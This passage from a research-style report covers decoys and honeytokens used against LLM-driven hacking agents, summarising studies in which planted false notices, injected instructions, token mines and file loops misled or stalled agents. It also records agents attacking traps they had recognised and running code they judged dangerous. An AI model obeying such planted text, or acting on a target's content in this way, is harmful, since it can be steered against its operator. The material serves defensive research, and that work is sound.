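To test the passwords, the researchers used the opening level of Bandit, a public hacking exercise where the player logs in to a server with a known password. They inserted one of 11 special characters at random positions in the password, between 1 and 20 times. A person opened the text in the editor nano and copied the password. The researchers gave the same text to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, and counted a detection whenever a model's version differed from the person's. Detection rates varied widely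 between characters, but some worked consistently on all four models.

The test shows that models and people can copy the same text differently, but a real intruder may not copy it in either way. An agent can write a command that takes the password straight from the file, so the model never retypes it. A human attacker's script would produce the same characters. The honeytoken therefore identifies how the intruder copied the password, which is good but not conclusive evidence of whether the intruder is an agent or a human. The defender also needs a decoy that records attempted passwords, since ordinary login servers usually don't.

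Normalisation would stop some of these honeytokens from identifying an intruder as an LLM, because an agent that removes invisible characters ends up with the same password as a person who never saw them. The alarm would still go off. To choose characters, defenders can repeat the test on another model instead of relying on the 2024 results. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, supply the data and estimate that the test takes two minutes of a person's time and two of computing. The test checks only the model's written answers, so a defender would still have to run a complete agent to learn what its harness removes.

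### Rare tokens

Some tokens can disrupt a model altogether. A tokeniser's vocabulary is fixed before the model is trained, and some of its entries rarely appear in the training text, so the model never learns a stable response to them. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that several such tokens in a row made some models produce nonsense. They call these sequences "token mines".

Researchers planted 5 to 10 rare tokens in the Bandit password and asked three downloadable models to read it. Llama 3.1 70B repeated a two-letter fragment over and over in one trial, and in another answered that the password was hidden in a picture made of text characters. Mistral 7B produced strings of brackets and letters. Falcon 7B confidently reported a password that followed the order of the keys on a keyboard. An invented password could be more useful to a defender than gibberish, because an agent may spend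 time trying it and each failed login leaves a record.

The researchers' software finds the tokens by going through a model's entire vocabulary and having GPT-4o judge whether each response is nonsense. The model has to run locally, but a compressed 70-billion-parameter model fits on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The defender has to repeat the search for each new model, because a token that is rare for one may be common for another or missing from its vocabulary. The mines are therefore best suited to an attacker who uses a downloadable model that the defender can identify. It helps to get the agent to reveal its model's name, as Pasquini and colleagues did with a required login field.

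Developers can also fix the weakness. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues reported it to Meta, Mistral and TII, which develops Falcon, in April 2025, and withheld the search software until a month after publication to give the companies time. As a simple fix, they suggested stopping the model when its confidence in the next token suddenly collapses. An attacker could add the same check to a harness and have it delete the offending text before trying again.

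## Exploiting judgement under uncertainty

A harness can strip strange characters from the input, but it can't filter out every ordinary sentence that might be false. The agent has to choose which sentences to treat as true and which leads to follow, often with no way to check them first.

### False notices and famous flaws

One of the simplest pieces of false evidence is a notice that the machine is already secure. In one of CHeaT's examples, a log entry states that someone has updated the system and fixed all known CVEs (publicly catalogued software flaws). After reading it, the agent gave up on the flaws it had been considering. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that even when such a log line was out of place, in the code of a web page, a model took the claim into account at every later step.

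A false patch notice is harder for an agent to disprove than a fake flaw. An agent that believes in a fake flaw will try to exploit it, and the failure is evidence that the flaw isn't there. But if it believes a false patch notice, it skips the attempt that would have shown the notice to be false. The attacker can get around this by having the agent try the likely exploits regardless of what it reads in the logs, though that takes time and makes the attack easier to detect.

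False version numbers send the agent after a flaw that doesn't exist. CHeaT's example is "OpenSSL 1.0.1". OpenSSL is widely used encryption software, and early releases of that version had Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that false version numbers misled agents more often when the version was infamous. They attribute this to training bias, which also draws agents to words common in hacking tutorials, such as "admin".

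Preferring famous flaws can be reasonable, since many machines once had them and ready-made tools exist to exploit them. But few servers still have Heartbleed, which became public in 2014. A model whose estimates reflect how often people wrote about a flaw, rather than how many machines have it today, will try to exploit it too readily.

Some lures hinder an attack more than a single failed exploit would. In one CHeaT payload, the agent reads that an account named "LLM" has a weak password from a well-known list, so it starts trying the passwords on that list. All three tools in the study would spend computing time on leads like this if the reward seemed valuable enough. Another payload is a script named as if it switches off the machine's security software, but running it raises an alarm.

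The lures didn't have to be subtle. In one example, the agent followed a link in a planted email even though the address contained "no_hackers/thisIsATrap". Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expected a skilled human to avoid such a link, but they didn't test this on people.

### Trails and loops

A defender can also chain lures so that each leads to the next. In CHeaT's "trail of bread crumbs", a log shows an administrator logging in from an address. The agent tries to connect to that address, then finds another log with a different address. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expect this to delay an agent rather than stop it.

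To test how far an agent would follow enticing folder names, researchers gave PentestGPT access to a file server with many ordinary folders and one called "private_docs", which contained 250 nested folders with similarly enticing names. In 20 trials, the agent consistently reached the deepest folder.

An agent that revised its expectations along the way would probably have stopped much earlier. Suppose it starts out thinking that the trail is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and that each folder in a genuine trail has a 20 percent chance of containing a document. After n folders without a document, the probability that the trail is genuine is

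0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 1)

The probability is about 10 percent after 10 folders and 1 percent after 20. The 20 percent figure is invented, but even at 2 percent, the probability would be below 1 percent by the bottom. The experiment measured how deep the agent went rather than how much time it lost, so the trap's practical value depends on how long each step takes.

A loop is a trail that leads back to its start. CHeaT builds one from three files. The first points to the second for the secret credentials. The second gives a username and points to the third for the password, and the third redirects to the first, as if the password had been moved there. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo identified the loop but followed it again to double-check, reasoning that they must have missed something. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, began inventing hidden files after three cycles and hidden credentials after eight.

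Forgetting can't fully explain this, because one cycle takes only three of the five commands that PentestGPT retains. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues think the repeated promise of credentials distorts the model's context. They report observing the behaviour but don't give a number of trials, so the three and eight cycles are examples rather than typical values.

An attacker can prevent simple loops without improving the model. The harness can count how often the agent opens each file and refuse after the second or third time. A long trail of files with new names would get past that check, but a limit on how many steps the agent may spend on one lead would stop it from following the trail indefinitely.

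### When taking the bait makes sense

An agent that follows a suspicious lead isn't necessarily making a mistake. Let p be the probability that the lead is a trap, g the gain if it is genuine, and c the cost of being caught. The agent should pursue the lead if

(1 − p)g > pc

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. Rearranged, the rule is that the agent should pursue any lead for which p is less than g / (g + c).

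Suppose an agent finds a file called "passwords.txt" and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it is a trap. If a real password is worth 100 points, the expected gain is 0.2 × 100 = 20 points. The right choice then depends on the penalty for being caught.

| Cost of being caught | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Pursue |
| 10 | 8 | Pursue |
| 25 | 20 | Either |
| 100 | 80 | Avoid |

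If the agent loses nothing by being caught, its suspicion should not affect what it does, and it should pursue even a lead that it thinks is 99 percent likely to be a trap.

Some attackers lose more than others when they fall for a decoy. A criminal who scans thousands of networks from rented servers may lose only one target and an easily replaced address, while a spy who has spent months inside a single network could lose everything. Defenders can also influence how much an attacker loses. An intruder who uses a honeytoken loses nothing if nobody monitors it, but loses access to the stolen account if staff respond by disabling that account within a minute.

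The rule also needs a term for time if the agent has other leads to follow. If pursuing a lead takes time worth t points, whether or not the lead is genuine, the condition becomes (1 − p)g > pc + t. With no penalty for being caught and t at 5 points, the agent in the example should give up once p reaches 95 percent. In a long trail or a loop, p should rise with every fruitless step until the next one is no longer worth taking. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to rank targets, with a penalty that represents budget wasted on honeypots.

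### Honeyquest for LLMs

The largest comparison of how people and models respond to bait started as *Honeyquest*, a questionnaire for people (Kahlhofer and Achleitner, 2024). It was designed to measure how enticing a trap is without installing it on a real system, and tested 25 deception techniques and 19 real security risks on 47 people. Each question shows text that an intruder might see, such as a file listing or a web server log. In slides about the study, Kahlhofer gives an example in which participants see harmless lines mixed with a real flaw and a trap, and answer the question "What is your next step?" The traps made people about 22 percent less likely on average to find a real flaw.

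Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026), who work at the security vendor Horizon3.ai, repeated the exercise with 21 models from 10 providers in *Honeyquest for LLMs*. Horizon3's summary, *Hacking the Hackers*, reports 10,962 decisions on 174 questions, which works out to three per model per question. According to the blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the models had to mark which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. Horizon3 compared the models' answers with those of the original 47 participants, whom it describes as red-teamers.

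The models took the bait about twice as often as the people did.

| Material containing the trap | Models took the bait | People took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| File listings | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings (.htaccess files) | 87% | 54% |
| Web server responses | 84% | 36% |
| Requests to a web server | 70% | 30% |
| Overall | 78.5% | 37% |

Rates for individual models ranged from 61 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, still well above the human average, to 92 percent for four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. More capable models weren't clearly more resistant. GPT-5.5 took the bait 72 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 73 percent, compared with 63 percent for Foundation-Sec, a security model with only 8 billion parameters.

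The models also found more of the real flaws, 77.6 percent compared with 44 percent for people. If Horizon3 counted the two kinds of line in the same way, the models attacked real flaws and traps at almost the same rate, while people slightly preferred the real flaws. Part of the difference between models and people may therefore come from thoroughness, since people can't fall for a trap they overlook.

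Decoys had drawn people away from real flaws, but they didn't do the same to the models. With decoys present, the models targeted real flaws 9.9 percent more often, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Horizon3 explains that an AI attacker can go after the decoy and the real flaw at the same time. That is plausible for a team of agents working in parallel, but the questionnaire couldn't test this because a model could mark several lines in one reply, so marking a decoy took no time away from the real flaw.

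### Recognising a trap and attacking it anyway

When a model named a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked 73.4 percent of the time and avoided the trap only 20 percent of the time. Opus 4.8 recognised a trap in 98 percent of cases and fell for one in 73 percent. Llama 4 Maverick recognised a trap in only 10 percent of cases but fell for one nearly as often, in 68 percent. Across the 21 models, the correlation between recognising traps and falling for them was close to zero (0.08).

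Horizon3's examples suggest that this gap between recognition and action includes several kinds of behaviour. One model called a password file an obvious honeypot and marked it for attack. Claude Opus 4.7 was less certain. It thought that a web server's extremely old version number might indicate many known flaws or a honeypot, and decided that it was "worth probing". Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as decoys, then attacked a planted line that it hadn't suspected.

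Kimi's answer is an ordinary failure to spot a trap. If the 73.4 percent includes many such cases, the gap is smaller than it appears. A model that mentions traps in nearly every answer may also suspect many real flaws, in which case its suspicion does little to help it tell the two apart. *Hacking the Hackers* doesn't report how often each model called a real flaw a trap, which is the figure needed to check this.

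Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, attributes the results to the models' training. According to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, he argues that models trained on public security data tend to open files such as fake login details because they repeat what they learned from that data. He concedes that a capable attacker may recognise the deception. If he is right about the cause, models should keep opening decoy files even when doing so makes their attacks less likely to succeed.

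But the models may also have been acting sensibly. The questionnaire set no penalty for being caught, so c was zero, and under the decision rule a model should then attack anything that might be genuine. A model following the rule would attack the traps it recognised as readily as those it missed, which is roughly what happened. Opus 4.7's remark about the old web server is consistent with this explanation.

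Two facts suggest that the lack of a penalty does not fully explain the models' behaviour. The models could mark a line as a trap, so it was strange for them to attack a line they had just called bait, even without a penalty. The people who answered the questionnaire also faced no penalty, yet they took the bait half as often. They may, however, have been cautious because getting caught matters in their jobs, or they may have read less carefully.

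The design leaves the question open. As hrbrmstr points out, each model answered in a single turn from one fixed prompt, with no tools and no memory, and Prinos, Brush and Denton themselves call for tests with complete agents. A live agent can take a quick look at a suspicious lead and then move on, an option the questionnaire didn't offer.

### Live agents and the cost of staying

In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) measured what live agents do after they fall for a trap. They built 11 web hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag, and added one trap at a time to a puzzle without changing its solution. One trap is a note giving the address of a supposed administrator's area. Another mentions a backup file that might give access, and a third shows a false example of what the flag looks like. Golinelli and colleagues count some traps as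 prompt injections, while others contain only false evidence.

The agents ran in OpenCode with a 30-minute limit and no warning about traps. They could check any number of possible flags. The main results cover 14 traps on the five puzzles that the models solved most often without traps. Each model had five attempts at each combination of trap and puzzle.

| Model | Runs in which it took the bait | Solved after taking the bait | Solved without taking it | Typical steps spent on decoys |
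|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% | 4 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% | 4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% | 14 |

DeepSeek followed decoys most often and was no less likely to solve the puzzle when it did. It used about 1.5 times its usual number of reasoning tokens when it first reached a decoy, then generally left. Trying a lead is reasonable when the only penalty for being wrong is four extra steps.

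GPT-OSS stayed on the decoy too long. Even without an alarm, this was a mistake because it used steps that could have gone toward finding the flag. Some of the difference between its 28 and 65 percent may exist because agents that are already stuck are more likely to wander into a decoy. But comparisons with trap-free runs suggest that the traps also had a real effect. Those that offered a false goal or a tempting place to explore typically reduced the number of flags GPT-OSS captured by half to two thirds.

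Agents that escaped a trap and found the flag still typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens than they did without a trap. The increase varied widely. One misleading error page added 39 turns to a puzzle that Gemma normally solved in about 10, although Gemma still solved it every time. Golinelli and colleagues did not compare the traps with harmless added text or test for statistical significance, so small differences between traps may be due to chance.

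They conclude that an agent's robustness depends more on getting out of traps than on avoiding them. That holds when touching a trap has no consequences. If touching a honeytoken raises an alarm, DeepSeek would be exposed in more than half of its runs, because it tends to take a quick look at traps.

### When the attacker pays for the mistake

Decoys tested by the security firm NebuSec in November 2026 did seriously compromise the attacker. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* reports that the decoys contained files that could run NebuSec's code on the attacker's side. In 36 runs against ARTEX, using six decoys, the code ran with full administrative control 33 times, including all 18 runs with a DeepSeek model and 15 of 18 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The container it took over holds ARTEX's database password and the keys to its paid AI services. Direct prompt injection failed in all eight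 attempts.

In many of these successes, the agent saw no danger because the code ran when the agent opened or copied a file during its normal work. Other decoys depended on the agent's judgement, offering working credentials as an incentive to run unfamiliar code. The agents ran this code even though they recognised that it was dangerous.

The operator's loss was real, but the agent may not have counted it as one. According to @IT, ARTEX did too little to warn its agents about files from a target. An agent whose only goal is to break in has little reason to protect its own container, so c can be high for the operator and close to zero in the agent's reasoning. ARTEX also failed to use the suspicion its agents did have. In one case, a worker opened a file that another worker had recorded a warning about, because ARTEX doesn't share such warnings between workers in real time.

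Poor reasoning still explains some of this behaviour. The assistants that Kanaan and colleagues tested acted on many notices they had rated untrustworthy, even though this could harm their users. The models in CHeaT's loop kept rereading files after recognising the loop, which gained them nothing.

Live agents can also be too quick to act on suspicion. In its October 2026 tests, Tracebit planted a fake penetration-testing report that described real targets as canaries. Four models (GPT-5.6 Cyber and models from the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek families) reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only 2 of 40 with it. Some agents believed the warnings and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. Tracebit gives this result for only four of its seven models, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

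These agents behaved very differently from the models in Honeyquest, which attacked most of the traps they recognised. One reason may be that the report stated a firm conclusion, apparently from an expert, while the Honeyquest models had only their own suspicions. In the rule's terms, the report raised p for every real target it named. The report was also hard to check safely, because testing a canary sets off its alarm. According to hrbrmstr, an earlier Tracebit study found that just telling agents that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success.

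None of these experiments varied the penalty for being caught, though doing so would be the most direct way to distinguish poor reasoning from sensible risk-taking. Researchers could tell an agent that its run will end as soon as it touches a decoy, ask it to estimate p for each lead, and see whether it becomes more selective as the penalty grows. If it does, an attacker could reduce the bait rates in Honeyquest by adding a sentence to the system prompt; otherwise, the attacker would need a better model or a harness that enforces caution.

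Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that an agent that distrusts everything can't act at all. Suppose a defender plants three false credentials for each real one and the agent can't tell them apart, so p is 75 percent. If the agent would lose as much by being caught as it would gain from a real credential, it should leave all four alone, including the real one. If it would lose only a tenth as much, it should try them, and its first attempt has a three in four chance of raising the alarm.

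## Do static traps work on newer models?

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues ran their experiments on models from 2024, and attackers have better ones now. Most of CHeaT's payloads are static traps, which the defender writes before the attack and can't reword if they fail. Two studies from 2026 tested static traps on newer models. In one, the traps made no difference to which targets the agents broke into, but in the other they cut the share of successful runs from 99 to 19 percent.

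### The argument that traps will last

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expect their traps to work on models they haven't tested, including future ones. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The weaknesses come from how LLMs are built and trained.
2. Developers will build and train later models in much the same way.
3. Traps that exploit these weaknesses will therefore work on later models too.

The claim about causes is most convincing for an agent's reliance on what it reads. CHeaT attributes this reliance to models having no internal way to check their input, but the agent's situation would be enough to cause it. Nothing in a log entry proves that the entry is true, so any intruder in an unfamiliar network, human or machine, has to act on text that the owner may have falsified. Better training can teach an agent to compare sources, but the agent still can't verify a log entry from the entry alone.

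Some of the other weaknesses look more like habits that training can change. CHeaT predicts that even reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, will exhaust one path before trying another. But in Golinelli and colleagues' puzzles, DeepSeek-V4 Flash typically left a decoy after four steps.

Like the models CHeaT tested, later models turn text into tokens and have a finite context window. But developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist prompt injection, according to *Say Shibboleth*. Harnesses have also become better at tracking what an agent has already seen.

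The least secure inference is that a particular trap will keep working because the weakness it exploits persists. People are still vulnerable to fraud, but fewer fall for a given scam once it is well known. Similarly, a model could still be unable to verify a log entry but learn that a web page comment announcing a famous flaw is probably bait.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues partly allow for this. They compare their strategies to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, and say that defenders can extend the strategies as new failings appear. Website owners have had to keep replacing CAPTCHAs as programs learned to solve them, so the comparison supports the idea that the method will last, but not that any particular payload will. They also point out that 11 of their 15 techniques depend on misinformation, which they consider hard to resist whatever the size or architecture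 of the model. Even if that is true of misinformation in general, newer models may not be misled by a specific sentence such as "There are no vulnerabilities on this host."

### CHeaT's results on models from 2024

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested the techniques one at a time. They wrote short false statements and other payloads and framed each in several ways, which gave them 249 payloads. They then planted each payload in 17 kinds of data that an agent might read, making 4,233 test items. Three attack tools (PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal) read the items, each using four different models, and another LLM judged whether the payload had worked.

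| Model | Average defence success rate | Five best techniques in the five best places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.7% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.3% | 75.8% |

The researchers had refined the payloads on GPT-4o alone, so the results for the other three models are evidence that a payload can work on models it wasn't refined on. GPT-4o even had the lowest average of the four. But these models were contemporaries, so the results are weaker evidence that the payloads will work on later models. The figures in the right-hand column are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the combinations after seeing how well each technique and location had performed.

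The models already differed in which payloads worked on them. Payloads designed to make the agent run a command worked on GPT-4o 75 percent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided such commands 44 percent of the time. The researchers attributed Sonnet's resistance to excessive caution.

These rates overstate how often a payload would hinder a real attack. The agent received each item directly, so it had no chance to overlook the payload. Misinformation also counted as a success once it entered the agent's notes, so a fake flaw would have counted even if the agent then disproved it in ten seconds.

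A second experiment avoided both problems by running complete attacks. PentestGPT, using GPT-4o, tried to gain root privileges on 11 machines built for hacking contests. It attacked each machine three times without traps and three times with 10 traps, drawn at random from the better combinations of technique and location. Two certified penetration testers supervised the runs. The agent compromised none of the machines when they had traps.

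The traps don't account for all of that. Even without them, the agent never gained root privileges on the two hard machines, and the stage-by-stage results show that it completed both the break-in and the later step to root on only five of the 11 machines. The number of runs in which the agent found a way in is more informative. It did so in 19 of 33 runs without traps and in none with them, a difference far too large to be chance.

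The traps stopped this agent, but it was a weak one. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report that it lacked some standard tools for gathering information and often failed because it made syntax errors in its commands. An agent that struggles to find real flaws has few good leads to compare with false ones.

Most of the payloads had little effect on another weak agent, HackingBuddy with GPT-4o, because the model tended to run the same standard command whatever it had just read. That command lists what the current user may do with administrator rights, which was enough to make progress on some easy machines.

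CHeaT also makes a case for planting many traps. If each of n traps works with probability p, and the traps work independently, the probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each trap has a 50 percent chance of catching the agent and the traps work independently, at least one of five will catch it 97 percent of the time. For Llama, the researchers estimate that this figure is above 95 percent with five of the payloads they class as traps. Independence is doubtful, though, because an agent that dismisses one suspicious comment on a web page will probably dismiss the next for the same reason.

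### Thirteen traps on web applications

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested static traps as a comparison for its own responsive decoy system. The test used 13 traps based on CHeaT's techniques, one of which also drew on Mantis, and all 13 were planted together. The targets were 15 web applications with known critical flaws, drawn at random from the CVE-Bench benchmark. The attacker was a newer, agentic release of PentestGPT, limited to 200 tool calls. Each model attacked each application up to three times, and the application counted as exploited if any attempt succeeded.

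| Model | Exploited without traps | Exploited with 13 static traps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Total | 29 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M3 exploited so few targets without traps that adding traps could make little difference. The evidence therefore comes mainly from Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3, which together exploited 24 of 30 targets both with and without traps.

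Allowing three attempts can hide a trap's partial effect. Suppose a trap reduced an agent's chance of success from 90 to 60 percent per attempt. The agent's chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts would fall only from 99.9 to 93.6 percent, and the table would probably look the same.

But the researchers also examined what the agents did, and found little sign of even a partial effect. They could trace no action to eight of the 13 traps. The other five led the agent to take one or two extra actions before it went back to the real flaw. In a broader comparison of six models, static traps affected, on average, less than a fifth of the roughly 20 opening steps that the researchers examined.

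This result counts against the idea that many weak traps add up to a strong defence. If each of the 13 traps had an independent 10 percent chance of stopping an attempt, together they would have stopped about three quarters of attempts. An effect that large would have shown up even with three attempts per target.

### Why the agents moved on

Wang, Zhao and colleagues sorted the 13 failures into three groups according to what the agents' records showed.

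**The trap didn't fit what the agent was trying to prove (six traps).** One comment claimed that the server ran OpenSSL 1.0.1 and had the Heartbleed flaw, a lure that was particularly effective in CHeaT's tests. But an agent that has just seen signs of a flaw in the application's database queries has no reason to pursue Heartbleed. The agents also ignored a pointer to a private exploit script, a planted instruction to report that there were no vulnerabilities, and a supposed IT notice recommending a command that would download and run code.

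**The agent could easily disprove five of the traps.** CHeaT's lure about a user named "LLM" with a weak password had led older tools to guess passwords. A newer agent checked the server's list of accounts, saw no such user and stopped pursuing it. An agent spent only two actions on a trail of administrator logs and private folders. It also took two actions on a script that supposedly switched off the alarms, which the agent recognised as an untrusted lure.

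**In two traps, the agent had better evidence for a real flaw.** In one, the researchers inserted backspace characters into the Apache web server's version number to hide it from the model. The agent recovered the correct version anyway and continued with an exploit it had already verified. It responded similarly to a false password containing special characters.

All three reasons fit the decision rule for following a suspicious lead. A lure that doesn't fit the agent's theory is unlikely to be useful. If a lure takes only one command to check, the agent can check it and move on with little effort. An agent that already has a verified exploit gives up more by spending time elsewhere. An agent could behave this way without identifying the text as a trap.

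These failures show only that a particular set of payloads didn't work, not that the underlying weaknesses are gone. When the same four models attacked the same applications, they spent about half of their tool calls inside the researchers' responsive decoy, so false evidence that stayed relevant could still deceive them for a long time.

The payloads may also have been weaker than they could have been. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used one version of each, while CHeaT had 249 framed payloads and planted the better ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also moved the traps into HTML comments and other text that the agent's tools would return from a web application. This probably made some of them less effective, since a tip about writable files is more useful to an intruder who already has a command line on the machine. CHeaT's results suggest that location matters little, but they come from tests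 in which the researchers gave the agent the text directly and asked what it would do next. In a long web page, a comment has to compete with everything else on the page for the agent's attention.

### Nine techniques in a cloud account

Tracebit got much better results in October 2026 with a different kind of trap. It tested seven models over 773 runs: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Claude Opus, GLM 5.3, and models from the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each agent started with a low-privilege identity in an AWS account and had two hours to explore. An agent succeeded if it reached at least one of nine objectives, which involved reading protected data, running code or gaining privileges.

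Tracebit tested nine techniques separately and then all together, with roughly 10 runs per model in each condition. Some traps were documents and others were services that answered the agent's requests. The services still count as static here because they followed fixed rules, and no model generated new content during the attack. Tracebit emphasises that this approach uses none of the defender's tokens, however long an attacker stays.

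The baseline account already had ordinary canaries, so the comparison shows what the new traps added to them. This made it a better control than the one in Tracebit's July study of guardrail triggers. *Optional Traps* notes that few studies of deception against LLM agents include an equally secure control without deception.

| Model | Runs reaching an objective, canaries only | With all nine techniques |
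|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | All | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | All | 3 of 10 |
| GLM 5.3 | All | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| All seven | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |

Tracebit left out runs in which the model refused to continue, the provider blocked it or something broke, so guardrails don't explain the drop. The traps also delayed the agents. After five minutes, agents had reached an objective in 41 of the 71 baseline runs and in none of the 70 runs with all nine techniques.

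The average number of objectives reached per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23, or by 91 percent. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reported this as a cut in attack success of up to 91 percent. For a defender who can't accept any loss, the more relevant figure is the share of runs that reached any objective, which fell from 99 to 19 percent.

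The traps hindered Astra but didn't reliably stop it. The average run grew from 9 to 81 minutes, and its average model cost rose from $5.55 to $21.77. Astra went from reaching 2.4 objectives per run to 1.1, so the cost per objective rose from $2.30 to about $20. Across the six models with complete cost records, it rose from $1.33 to $31.10. A cost of $20 or $30 per objective would deter few serious attackers. Tracebit says that wasting attackers' money matters less than keeping agents from their objectives, because some attackers have plenty of money and can run many attempts in parallel.

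The 81 minutes also include work that Astra did after reaching an objective, as well as useful investigation, so not all of that time is warning time for the defender.

### A false report and real encryption

The techniques worked in very different ways. One was meant to get the agent to boast about its access and intentions, which would help a defender recognise it. The two most informative results come from a trap meant to change what the agent attacks and another meant to keep it busy.

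The first is the fake penetration-testing report that labelled real targets as canaries. On its own, it stopped GPT-5.6 Cyber and the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models almost every time. It avoids two of the problems that defeated AgentSnare's static traps. It is relevant whatever the agent's theory, because it is about the targets the agent is considering, and the agent can't disprove it without risking an alarm.

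Astra, by contrast, reached objectives sooner with the report than without it, according to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, a fuller account of the same study. Tracebit doesn't explain why. An agent that doesn't believe the report's warnings may be able to use its list of supposed canaries to find things worth attacking. If so, a static trap that protects against weaker models could help a stronger one, and the defender can't know in advance which kind will attack.

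Staged encryption carries less of that risk. It gives the agent encrypted material that takes real work to crack. It raised GLM 5.3's average time to reach a first objective from 4.0 to 31.2 minutes, although the model still reached one in all 10 runs. The delay of about 27 minutes is more than three times the head start of about eight minutes that Tracebit's ordinary decoys gave defenders in earlier tests, but it helps only if someone responds to the alarm.

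A more intelligent model won't necessarily escape this trap quickly. It can detect a false version number by checking how the server behaves, but it can't tell whether well-encrypted data is valuable without decrypting it, so it has to guess and decide how much time to spend on the data.

The GLM figure is a fair comparison because every run reached an objective, both with and without the trap. Tracebit's timings for other models can mislead because they leave out runs that never succeeded. With a technique called HTTP parser pressure, for instance, GPT-5.6 Cyber failed in six of ten runs, so its average time covers only the other four.

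In one run, a new model showed what looks like an old weakness when given a new payload. GLM 5.3 worked through 825 pages from a decoy service that kept returning the same six fragments. It recognised that the service was effectively endless but kept investigating. In a run with HTTP parser pressure, it wrote that "the treadmill MUST end somewhere." GPT-4o had behaved much the same way in CHeaT's loop of three files.

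### Why the two 2026 studies disagree

Both studies tested GLM 5.3. AgentSnare's static traps had no effect on the number of targets it exploited, while Tracebit's cut its success from every run to two runs in 10. The model's age or ability can't explain that difference, so it must come from the traps, the test environment or the scoring. Neither study varied these separately, so the explanations below are inferences.

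Scoring explains part of the difference. Tracebit counted single runs, while Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave each agent three chances. An agent that succeeds in 30 percent of independent runs, as Opus did against all nine techniques, has a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three. GLM 5.3 would go from 20 to 49 percent, and Astra from 80 to 99 percent. Tracebit's traps would then look considerably weaker, but still much stronger than AgentSnare's 13, because four of the models never succeeded in 40 runs. Tracebit's agents also had an easier goal, since any of nine objectives counted as success.

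Which measure is more realistic depends on what happens after a failed attempt. An attacker can restart an agent for a few dollars. But if the first attempt touched a canary and the defenders responded, the account would already be locked when the agent tried again.

The surroundings probably matter more. In CVE-Bench, the agent faces one application with a serious flaw, and once it finds that flaw, it has little reason to look at anything else on the server. An agent in an unfamiliar cloud account has to explore to learn what is there and what each permission gives access to, and it is looking for documents, credentials and internal services. CHeaT's contest machines, where traps also did well, required a similar search through files and settings.

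A trap is better placed in something that gives the agent a next step, such as a service that returns another page or a file that needs cracking, than in a comment on a web page. A comment contains only a claim, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring it. Many of AgentSnare's static traps were claims of this kind, whereas several of Tracebit's gave the agent work to do.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (November 2026) suggests that static decoys can also protect web applications if they suit the application. It describes decoys planned in advance from a service's source, combined with a system that routes the attacker to an isolated copy of the service. In a comparison of static and dynamic deception, the static plan alone already had about as much effect on real compromises as the test could measure. This differs from AgentSnare's test because routing can take the agent away from the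 real target without its agreement, whereas a planted comment has to persuade the agent to leave the target alone.

Each study also produced the result that suited the people who ran it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues had built a responsive system and needed to show that static traps weren't enough. Tracebit sells decoys and says it is already adding these techniques to its products. A useful next experiment would be to plant AgentSnare's 13 texts in Tracebit's account, or to rewrite them to fit the flaw in each web application. If they then worked on GLM 5.3, the original problem would have been their lack of relevance, not that they were static.

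Static traps may become less effective against newer models. Tracebit found more capable models harder to deceive, and it expects its research to end up in the training data for new ones. But it doubts that anyone can train a highly effective attacker that never falls for deception, because an attacker has to follow promising leads in unfamiliar environments. Astra's results support both views. It reached an objective in eight of 10 runs despite all nine techniques, but its average run took 72 minutes longer.

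## Attackers who expect deception

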